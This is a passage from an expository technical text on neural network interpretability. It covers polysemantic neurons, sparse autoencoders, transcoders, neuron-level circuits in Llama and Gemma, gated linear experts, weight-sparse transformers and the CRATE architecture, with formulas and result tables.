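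*Incidental polysemanticity*, their earlier report from 2023, works this out for a small autoencoder with $n$ features and at least as many neurons. Each training input contains exactly one feature. If $W_i$ is the list of weights that connect feature $i$ to the $m$ neurons, the loss for that feature is

$$\left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} \text{ReLU}(W_i\cdot W_j)^2 + \lambda \sum_k |W_{ik}|$$

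The first two terms also appear in the toy model of superposition. The third penalizes absolute values and is the only thing that privileges the neuron basis here, because the hidden layer has no activation function.

During training, the first term pushes each weight up in proportion to its size, while the penalty pushes them all down by the same amount. Ignoring constant factors, a positive weight $w$ changes at the rate

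$$\left(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\right) w - \lambda$$

If $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ is 0.9 and $\lambda$ is 0.02, weights above 0.2 grow and weights below it shrink. As $\lVert W_i\rVert^2$ approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

Two features have the same largest neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and at least one of them is driven off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the wrong reading, as it does for opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition, and neither feature has any reason to move. Half of the collisions are of this harmless kind, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

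$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 neurons and four in a layer of 4,096. Its predictions matched experiments fairly well over this range. The predicted number falls to one only at about 16,000 neurons, or 64 neurons per feature, so widening the layer is an inefficient way to remove polysemantic neurons.

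These neurons, unlike the ones that the cross-entropy argument predicts, don't help the network, because a network with one neuron per feature would do equally well. A change to the training process might therefore remove them without making the model worse, as the negative biases did for Jermyn and colleagues. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests an untested way to do this, which is to copy a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights, add a little noise to the incoming ones and train further, in the hope that each copy would keep one feature.

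We don't know how much of the polysemanticity in real networks arises this way. The features in this model never occur together. If they did, a pair with opposite signs would cancel, and training would tend to separate them. But unrelated features seldom occur together in text either, so this tendency may be weak in practice. The mechanism also needs neurons with activations of both signs, which a layer of gated neurons has but a ReLU layer doesn't. And language models aren't usually trained with a penalty on their activations, although Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

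### Specialised neurons in regression tasks

More recent work shows that ordinary MLPs can develop specialised neurons without any special starting point or penalty. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons to predict a number from data that falls into clusters. Within cluster $c$, the answer depends on a single direction $v_c$, and each cluster has its own:

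$$y = g_c(v_c \cdot x) + \text{noise}$$

The network received no cluster labels, so to predict well it had to infer which cluster each input came from and then use the right direction.

Abedsoltan and colleagues called a neuron specialised if its incoming weights lay almost entirely in the plane formed by one cluster's centre and that cluster's direction $v_c$. For each specialised neuron, they measured the share of its squared activation that came from that cluster, counting all clusters equally. The table gives the percentage of active neurons that were specialised and, among those, the percentage that got more than half of their squared activation from their cluster.

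| Activation function | Specialised, 25 clusters | Mainly one cluster | Specialised, 50 clusters | Mainly one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 22% | 99.5% |
| GeLU | 78% | 46% | 75% | 65% |
| ReGLU | 44% | 96% | 75% | 99% |
| SwiGLU | 58% | 72% | 40% | 69% |

ReGLU is a gated unit like SwiGLU but with ReLU in the gate. Neurons with randomly oriented weights were essentially never specialised, so chance can't explain these figures. The percentages for different activation functions are hard to compare because the networks had different numbers of active neurons. In the 25-cluster experiment, the ReLU network had about 3,900 active neurons and the GeLU network only about 430, so the ReLU network had more specialised neurons despite its lower percentage.

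A neuron can be perfectly specialised and still respond to many clusters. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 on both the coordinate that marks cluster $c$ and the coordinate along $v_c$. In its own cluster, the marker is about 1 and cancels the bias, so the neuron fires whenever the second coordinate is positive. In the other 24 clusters, the marker is about 0, so the neuron fires only when the second coordinate exceeds 1, which happens about 16% of the time. Only about 22% of the neuron's activation then comes from its own cluster. A strongly negative bias again greatly reduces the response to other clusters. With a weight of 3 on the marker and a bias of −3, the share from its own cluster rises to about 99%, ignoring the small spread in the marker's values.

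For a simplified version of the task with very small starting weights, Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that every neuron aligns with one cluster early in training. The cluster depends on the neuron's random starting direction, and all clusters are equally likely. By their bound, 196 neurons are enough to cover 25 clusters with 99% probability. The proof concerns the direction of the weights and doesn't show that the neurons become monosemantic.

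Each neuron here settles on one cluster. By chance, two neurons may settle on the same cluster, but this only makes them partly redundant. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, chance can instead make a neuron polysemantic, because each feature settles on one neuron and two features can settle on the same one.

Specialisation also improved the MLPs' performance. With one or two clusters, a method that learns a single set of important directions for all the data did about as well as the MLPs. As the number of clusters grew, the MLPs outperformed it, because a direction that matters in one cluster is irrelevant in the others. A network can therefore develop specialised neurons because they help it learn from limited data, which is a more robust reason than the choice between equally good minima in Jermyn's experiments.

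These networks had more than 80 neurons for every cluster and trained on squared error, both of which weaken the cross-entropy argument. The standard for monosemanticity was also looser than Jermyn's, since a neuron could get almost half of its activation from other clusters and still qualify. Each input belonged to exactly one of a few well-separated clusters, whereas a word in a sentence has a language, a topic, a grammatical role and many other properties at once.

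## The move from neurons to learned dictionaries

By October 2023, Anthropic's interpretability team had given up on training language models whose neurons are all monosemantic. Instead, it fitted new directions to the activations of ordinary trained models. A year earlier, the team's *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) had described both options among three ways to deal with superposition: build models without it, find the feature directions in a finished model, or combine the two, for example by training a model with less superposition so that its features are easier to find.

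In toy networks, a penalty on the sum of the hidden activations was enough to remove superposition, though it raised the loss. Elhage and colleagues expected removing superposition to hurt language models much more, because many of their features are extremely rare. For example, language models know about several members of the Elhage team, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A model that gave every such feature its own neuron would need very many neurons.

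A model without superposition would have been useful even if it performed badly. Researchers could have listed its features by listing its neurons, then used the list to check methods for studying ordinary models. Finding feature directions after training doesn't hurt performance, but it leaves researchers without a list to check against. The argument for combining the two approaches was that training should settle on the amount of superposition that minimizes the loss. Near that minimum the loss changes little, so reducing superposition slightly should barely raise the loss.

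### Why Anthropic dropped the first strategy

Experiments with SoLU and sparse activations had exposed several problems, some of which count more than others against designing activation functions for interpretable neurons. The extra LayerNorm could restore suppressed features, but that is a flaw in one design. The weaker effect at 64 layers was seen in only one pair of models. Relying on top examples weakens the evidence that SoLU worked but doesn't show that a better design would fail.

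The cross-entropy problem is more general because it applies to any layer with too few neurons, whatever its activation function. It is also the only one of these problems that Bricken and colleagues give as their reason for abandoning the strategy. They had been willing to accept a large loss of performance for a model they could study, but their models without superposition still had polysemantic neurons, so those models weren't useful for research either.

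Other researchers have continued to change how models are trained. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, for example, force most of a model's weights to zero and report a trade-off between capability and interpretability.

Researchers outside Anthropic also turned to learned dictionaries. Lee Sharkey and his co-authors followed up *Toy Models of Superposition* by using a sparse autoencoder to recover features from toy models, with some early success. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others then applied the method to language models in a paper that appeared shortly before Anthropic's.

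### How a sparse autoencoder works

The underlying problem is older than language models. Neuroscientists had proposed that brains represent information with a few active signals out of many. In the 1990s, researchers decomposed photographs in this way and found components that resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Given many vectors $h$, the problem is to find a dictionary $D$ and, for each vector, a list $z$ with few nonzero entries such that $h \approx Dz$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the classical methods usually run a separate search for every vector, which takes too long for modern language models.

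A sparse autoencoder replaces that search with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. For an activation vector $x$ from the layer under study, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The encoder $W_e$ turns $x$ into a longer list of activations $f$, one for each hidden unit. The decoder $W_d$ has one column per unit, which is that unit's direction in the original layer. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a constant vector plus the directions of the active units, each scaled by its activation. Training minimises

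$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the loss penalises activity. The decoder's columns all have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every column, without becoming any sparser.

The pentagon from the toy model, with five features in two dimensions, shows how an autoencoder can separate features that no pair of axes could. Suppose the autoencoder has one unit for each of the five directions, and each unit multiplies its reading by 1.45 and then subtracts 0.45. When one feature is present at full strength, its reading stays at 1. The false readings of 0.31 for its two neighbours drop to about 0, and ReLU sets the negative readings for the other two features to 0. Only one unit is active, and the decoder rebuilds the original vector from it.

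This works less well for weak features. At half strength, the correct unit has an activation of only 0.28, and below a strength of about 0.31 its activation is zero. The penalty causes a similar error even without interference. If a single feature has strength $s$, the loss is $(s - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = s - \lambda/2$. Every activation is therefore slightly too small, and any feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ has an activation of zero.

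More powerful methods could avoid some of these errors, but Bricken and colleagues had tried several and found significant overfitting. They also worried that such methods might recover features that the model can't access. Recovering a sparse vector exactly is computationally intractable in general, so a language model can't be doing it at every layer. A sparse autoencoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model's own layers at separating features.

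### A privileged basis outside the model

Like an MLP layer, the autoencoder's hidden layer has a privileged basis because it applies ReLU to each coordinate separately. The sparsity penalty also depends on the axes. ReLU neurons normally have an arbitrary scale, but fixing the lengths of the decoder's columns removes it, leaving only the order of the units arbitrary.

The layer that the autoencoder reads doesn't need a privileged basis. Suppose someone rotates that layer, so that $x$ becomes $Rx$. Replacing $W_e$ with $W_e R^{T}$, $W_d$ with $R W_d$ and $b_d$ with $R b_d$ gives

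$$W_e R^{T}(Rx - R b_d) = W_e(x - b_d)$$

If the activations are rotated by $R$ and a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder are rotated to match, its units have the same activations as before. The reconstruction becomes $R\hat{x}$, and the error has the same length because rotations preserve lengths. A sparse autoencoder can therefore be used on the residual stream as well as on MLP neurons. Adam might still make training easier under some rotations than others, but the method itself doesn't depend on the rotation.

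The new basis can also be much wider than the layer. SoLU could at best give each neuron one feature, so any features beyond the number of neurons had to share neurons or go unrepresented. An autoencoder can have a unit for each of these features, and because training it doesn't change the model's weights, its units can be interpretable without making the model worse. Its squared-error loss also avoids cross-entropy's bias toward polysemantic units, although features that often occur together can still end up in one unit.

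### The dictionaries of 2023

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons. They trained the transformer on 100 billion tokens and then trained autoencoders on 8 billion of its MLP activation vectors. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 units, and most of the analysis concerns one with 4,096. Of those units, 168 never fired on 100 million examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million, and they left both groups out of their ratings.

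One of the remaining units responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the unit is active. That share is 25% when the unit is barely active and 98% when its activation exceeds 5, so most of the non-Arabic tokens activate it only weakly.

Someone who looked only at neurons would have missed this feature. Its direction has coefficients of at least 0.1 in absolute value on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. The researchers searched the top 20 examples for every neuron and found only one with Arabic script. The neuron with the most similar activations to the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

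Removing the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The autoencoder had learned only from activations, not from the model's predictions, so this result is independent evidence that the model uses the direction.

To see whether such units were typical, Adam Jermyn, a coauthor of the paper, scored 412 activation intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations and scored how well an explanation fitted them and the output weights. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

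The only human rater was also an author, so his ratings could have been biased, but features also scored higher than neurons in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation for each feature or neuron and then used it to judge which output tokens that feature or neuron promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

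The team also compared dictionaries from two transformers that differed only in their random seeds. A typical feature's best match in the other model had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of this gap may arise because each feature had 4,096 possible matches, while each neuron had 512. In another test, the team shuffled the trained transformer's weights and fitted a dictionary to the result. Many of this dictionary's units responded to single tokens, and the team couldn't make much sense of the others, so the text alone doesn't explain the trained model's richer features.

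Several learned features, including those for base64, hexadecimal text and capitals, resembled neurons from the one-layer SoLU model. This is modest evidence that real features had their own neurons in that model, at least in these cases.

### What a dictionary costs

A dictionary leaves part of the layer unexplained. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the 4,096-unit dictionary's reconstruction, the loss rose 21% as much as it would have if they had removed the activations, which they describe as recovering 79% of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 units and a weak penalty recovered 94.5%. They warn against reading too much into these percentages because they expect a long tail of features that each contribute very little to the average loss.

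The features researchers find also depend on the dictionary size they choose. With 512 units, Bricken and colleagues found one feature for base64. With 4,096 they found three: one mainly for letters, one mainly for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. They conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set, in which case the exact size wouldn't matter much.

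*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) is less optimistic. It finds that larger dictionaries contain some units similar to those in smaller ones and others that capture things the smaller ones missed. It also trains a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, which breaks many of them into simpler parts. Because a small dictionary can be incomplete and a large one can contain units that aren't basic, the paper advises trying several sizes for each task. Dictionaries have grown much larger. Shi and colleagues cite one with 34 million units for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were live.

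The model's activation function acts on neurons rather than learned features, and each feature is usually a combination of many neurons. Tracing how one feature affects another through an MLP layer can therefore involve a very large number of neurons. *Transcoders* avoid this by replacing the layer with a wider, sparser approximation that predicts the layer's output from its input. This makes the connections between features easier to trace, but they belong to the approximation, which may not work the same way as the original layer.

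### Circuits made of neurons

These costs would be easier to accept if neurons were clearly worse. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, question this for *circuits*, the small parts of a model that account for a particular behaviour. They argue that earlier comparisons should have used the MLP layer's hidden units, which have a privileged basis, instead of the coordinates of the layer's output, which lies in the residual stream.

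Their main test is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and harder sentences put other nouns or clauses between the subject and the verb. The test uses four sets of such sentences, each with 300 pairs for finding a circuit and 40 for testing it. The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

To test a circuit $C$, they fix every unit outside it at its average activation over the dataset. *Faithfulness* measures how much of the model's score survives:

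$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed at its average. If $M$ scores 4 and $\varnothing$ scores 0, a circuit that scores 3.6 has a faithfulness of 0.9. *Completeness* is calculated with the same formula, but with the units inside the circuit fixed and the rest left free. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the model has another way to do the task.

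A circuit of hidden neurons needed to be only about a hundredth the size of a circuit of output coordinates. When the researchers chose the neurons by integrated gradients, the neuron circuit was still somewhat larger than a circuit of sparse autoencoder units. Integrated gradients multiplies the change in a unit's activation between the singular and plural sentences by the average slope of the score over that change.

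Switching to a method called RelP closed the remaining gap. RelP treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and part of each gate as constants, which makes the score easier to divide among units. This reduces a gated neuron to a product, and RelP halves the product's gradient to avoid double counting. Without the halving, multiplying each input by its gradient for a product of 2 and 3 gives 6 and 6, a total of 12 for an output of 6.

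With RelP, about 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. Results followed the same pattern on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

The researchers used RelP only to select the neurons and measured the circuits on the original model, so the small circuits do exist. It is less certain that neurons and autoencoder units are equally good, since a selection method better suited to autoencoders might find smaller circuits for them too. But the autoencoder circuits could include the reconstruction error as an extra unit, an advantage that neurons don't need.

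### Sparse circuits and monosemantic neurons

A sparse circuit is evidence that the information for a task is concentrated on a few neuron axes. If information about whether the subject is singular or plural were spread evenly over 10,000 neurons, the best 200 would carry about 2% of it. Sparse circuits therefore support some degree of alignment with the neuron axes, and the much larger circuits of output coordinates suggest that the choice of axes matters.

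It doesn't follow that the neurons are monosemantic. Suppose a neuron responds to plural nouns and to chess openings. No sentence in the test mentions chess, so the neuron would behave exactly like a detector of plurals. Elhage and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that a set of directions that works on a narrow kind of input isn't enough for claims about a model's safety, which have to hold for all inputs.

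The number 200 also depends on what Arora and colleagues held constant. Neurons outside the circuit keep their average activations, so whatever is common to all the sentences stays in place, including any signal that a verb comes next. The circuit therefore explains the choice between a singular and a plural verb, but doesn't contain everything the model needs to process the sentence. They also tried setting the other neurons to zero, using sentences without singular-plural pairs, and hidden neurons still gave the smallest circuits.

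A second experiment shows that neurons can be useful but imprecise. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

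But one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Both neurons help produce the right answer here, but their meanings in other texts differ from their roles in this circuit. Arora and colleagues also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

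### Neurons inside transcoders

In a follow-up, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are near copies of neurons. They studied 13 public transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. These models have gated MLP layers, so each neuron counts as two features, one for each sign of its activation. With the gate open, the activation is roughly the product of two inputs $g$ and $u$, and

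$$4gu = (g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2$$

A large positive activation therefore means a large $g+u$, and a large negative one means a large $g-u$. So the neuron's input direction is the sum of its two input weight vectors for positive activations and their difference for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its input and output directions both have a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding directions of a single neuron. In a model with 2,560 residual stream dimensions, a random direction's best match among 20,480 others would usually have a cosine similarity below 0.1, so these matches can't be chance.

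In one transcoder two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 9% of the features but 64% of the activations. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37% and 83%. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers. This fits the results of Arora and colleagues, because the transcoder features in a late-layer circuit often correspond to individual neurons.

The neuron features also match the original layer better than the other features do. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how small changes in the input affect the outputs of the layer and of the transcoder. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while the other features alone scored about 0.05.

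Other transcoder features often changed from one training run to the next. Of a million features in one transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second one trained from a different random start. That is close to the number of neurons in the layer, 20,480, but fewer than half of the 22,000 were neuron features. In these transcoders, many of the remaining features had stayed near their random starting directions, so their instability may reflect the training method more than what the model represents. With a different training method, most active features moved well away from their starting points, and a substantial number of features without a matching neuron recurred across runs.

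Direct comparisons between neurons and transcoder features had mixed results. These comparisons used only the strongest neuron activations in a layer, typically around 50 per token.

| Test | Better result |
|---|---|
| Matching the layer's output | Transcoder features |
| Matching the whole model's predictions | Neurons, after training a linear correction |
| Recognising concepts in 113 classification tasks | Neurons, or equal |
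| Having a unit for a particular two-word phrase | Transcoder features |
| Consistency of the strongest activations | About equal |
| Consistency over the whole range of activations | Transcoder features |

The neurons' advantage in matching predictions may come partly from the correction, because its training included the model's predictions, whereas a transcoder normally learns only to match the layer's output. Without the correction, the neurons did poorly at matching both the predictions and the layer's output.

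The last two rows reproduce the problem with the SoLU ratings. A language model could tell neurons apart by their strongest examples about as well as it could transcoder features, but it did noticeably worse on neurons when the examples came from the whole activation range. So the neurons are still polysemantic in the ordinary sense. Keeping only the strongest activations reduces this problem and preserves enough of the model's computation for the neurons to be useful.

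Dictionaries also remain better at separating some concepts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in one layer, while the transcoder has cleaner features for "red" that each combine two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features. These results also concern MLP layers. The residual stream has no neurons, so researchers still need another way to find interpretable directions there.

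The difference was largest for two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that most strongly activated the best unit. That text contained the right phrase for 76% of transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Neurons did better in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, where the best neuron matched the phrase in 20% of cases. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons but uses only some blocks of them for each token.

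## Later architectures built for interpretable units

Several researchers have adapted for interpretability the mixture-of-experts architecture used by Gemma 4 26B-A4B, whose neurons did better on two-word phrases. This architecture replaces a block's single MLP layer with many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Engineers like the design because most of the model's parameters require no computation on any given token. It also adds neurons with little extra computation, and toy networks became monosemantic most easily when they had plenty of neurons. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function.

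### Linear neurons behind a gate

Each neuron in Schug's layer has an input direction $w^{\text{in}}_i$ and an output direction $w^{\text{out}}_i$, as in an ordinary MLP. For a normalised residual stream vector $z$, the layer computes

$$\sum_{i:\, g_i \neq 0} g_i\,(w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot z)\; w^{\text{out}}_i$$

A gate gives each neuron a weight $g_i$, and all but eight of the weights are zero. Without the gate, the input and output matrices would multiply out into one matrix, and the neurons would not form a privileged basis. The gate makes them one because it includes or omits each neuron as a whole. If we replaced two neurons with mixtures of the two, a gate that selected only one mixture would include parts of both original neurons.

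The gate chooses neurons by computing two short lists of scores from $z$. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of entries, one from each list, and its score is their sum. For example, the lists (3, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 1) give scores for nine neurons. The highest scores are 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 1 = 4, so a gate that picks two neurons gives them weights of 5 and 4 and sets the other seven to zero. In one of Schug's larger models, two lists of 100 scores cover 10,000 neurons. The layer has 16 such gates, each with its own neurons, and adds up their outputs. For each token, 128 of the layer's 160,000 neurons (0.08%) are active.

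Schug emphasises that the layer is linear once the gating weights are fixed, but those weights also depend on $z$. A small change in $z$ can change which neurons the gate selects. While the selection stays the same, each $g_i$ is linear in $z$, so multiplying it by $w^{\text{in}}_i \cdot z$ gives a quadratic function. An active neuron therefore behaves like a gated unit without the Swish, which helps explain how the layer can work without an activation function.

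In tests with 1.2-billion-parameter models, Schug found that adding an activation function made the model considerably worse. Schug also tried the gate from PEER, an earlier design whose single-neuron experts do have activation functions.

| Version of the layer | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear neurons | 18.19 |
| Linear neurons with PEER's gate | 18.30 |
| Swish added | 20.64 |
| GeLU added | 20.84 |
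| ReLU added | 21.09 |

One possible reason is that the gate has already selected the neurons to use. ReLU then wastes one of only eight places if it sets a selected neuron to zero.

### The comparison at equal compute

A layer with many inactive neurons has far more parameters than an ordinary layer that needs the same computation, so comparing models with equal numbers of parameters would be misleading. Schug instead fixed four compute budgets, from $10^{17}$ to $6 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, and trained models of several sizes within each, with larger models training on less text. Schug compared the layer with GeLU and SwiGLU layers, a mixture of 16 experts with two active, and PEER.

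Designs with more parameters per operation generally did better. Schug claims in the abstract that the linear neurons improved perplexity across the budgets, but calls their performance competitive in the discussion. It is safer to conclude that they performed at least as well as the best alternatives. Schug chose the learning rate and related settings on a SwiGLU model, which if anything favoured SwiGLU, the older design.

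The comparison counts operations, though, and current chips are much faster at dense matrix multiplication than at fetching scattered neurons. Schug acknowledges that equal budgets don't mean equal training times. The extra parameters also use memory. The largest budget is small, since one H100 chip running at its peak rate of about $10^{15}$ operations per second could finish it in under two hours. SoLU also performed well, so the more important question is how the new neurons affect interpretability.

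### A case study in factual recall

Schug studied this in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. For each token, the gating weights identify the linear circuit that processed it, and the cosine similarity between two sets of weights measures how similar two circuits are. One can interpret a circuit by looking up its closest neighbours in a collection of circuits from other stories. In the phrase "big dog named Max", the circuit for "dog" was close to circuits for "dog" elsewhere, and next to those for "bunny", "kitten", "cat" and "mouse". The circuit for "Max" resembled those for other names. The method failed for "wore", whose nearest neighbours were far away and had no apparent connection to it.

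These similarities don't show that the circuits affect what the model predicts, so Schug also intervened on them. The test used nouns and adjectives that often occur together in the stories, as in "The turtle was slow". Schug ran the model on one such prompt without its adjective, but replaced some of its gating weights with those from a prompt about a different noun. Let $m$ be the logit of the original noun's adjective minus the logit of the other noun's adjective. The effect of the replacement is

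$$\frac{m(\text{original prompt, replaced gates}) - m(\text{original prompt})}{m(\text{other prompt}) - m(\text{original prompt})}$$

If $m$ is 3 for the turtle prompt and −3 for the other, and the replacement lowers it from 3 to 1.5, the effect is 0.25. An effect of 1 would mean that changing the gates changed $m$ as much as changing the whole prompt.

Replacing the gating weights had moderate effects. The effect was larger at the noun than at "was", which suggests that the model retrieves the fact as soon as it reaches the noun. Replacing the weights in the second layer had the largest effect of any single layer, but replacing them in all four layers had a much larger one. Schug suggests that other parts of the network, such as the token embeddings, also store some of these facts.

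This is causal evidence that the choice of neurons carries some factual information. It reveals little about individual neurons, because each intervention changes a whole set of them. Schug doesn't test whether a single neuron responds to one thing across many texts. The study also doesn't include a comparison with an ordinary MLP layer, whose activations might well be similar for "dog" and "kitten" too.

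### Limiting the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) kept the GeLU activation function but set most of the entries in every weight matrix to zero. After each training step, they zeroed all but the largest weights in each matrix, and they gradually reduced the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each point where a layer reads, processes or writes information.

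Sparse weights privilege the coordinates of the residual stream as well as the neurons. In an ordinary transformer, we can rotate the stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. In a weight-sparse model, the adjusted matrices would no longer be sparse. For example, a neuron that reads only the first coordinate has weights (1, 0), but after a 45-degree rotation it needs (0.71, 0.71), two connections instead of one. Similarly, a neuron needs ten connections to read all of a feature spread over ten coordinates. A limit on connections therefore favors putting the feature on one coordinate.

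Gao and colleagues measured the effect with 20 small tasks they wrote about Python code. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct answer, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

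The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single mark. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model must predict the matching mark.

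Gao and colleagues also used a circuit for nested lists to predict a failure. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, and the circuit estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. They reasoned that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting an unfamiliar failure is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible description of some neurons, although the team had chosen these circuits partly because they looked simple.

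### What sparse weights cost

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Better software might narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues doubt that it can close. Chips process dense blocks of numbers efficiently, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The team also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

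Within that range, widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its performance and its interpretability. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made it more interpretable but worsened its performance.

The units still aren't all monosemantic. Some units in the quotation-mark circuit kept the same meaning across all the training data, but others didn't. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several units that also had other functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

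Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect. If this works for larger models, researchers could study a narrow behaviour, such as deception, without replacing the model people use. So far the evidence comes from two examples in a four-layer model.

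### Sparse coding as a layer

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, built something close to a sparse autoencoder into the transformer itself. Their architecture, CRATE, is called "white-box" because its designers derived each layer from a mathematical objective: compress the token vectors, then describe them with few active units. In place of an MLP, it has a dictionary $D$ and two steps of a standard method for finding sparse codes:

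$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}\left(\eta D^{T}z - \eta\lambda\right), \qquad a_2 = \text{ReLU}\left(a_1 - \eta D^{T}(Da_1 - z) - \eta\lambda\right)$$

The layer's output is $Da_2$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\lambda$ controls the sparsity. The first step is a ReLU layer with a negative bias, much like the layers in which Jermyn and colleagues obtained monosemantic neurons. The second step subtracts what the active units already account for.

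Suppose two units have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the input equals the first. With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the first step gives activations of 0.9 and 0.7. The second unit is active only because its direction overlaps the first. After the second step, the activations are 0.34 and 0, so only the correct unit remains active. Units here compete only if their directions overlap, whereas in SoLU every neuron competes with every other.

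To score the units, one language model wrote an explanation of each unit from examples of its activations, and another used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other text. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, multiplied by 100 in the table. Each cell gives CRATE's score first and GPT-2's second.

| Layers | Strongest and random texts | Random texts only | Shorter excerpts |
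|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

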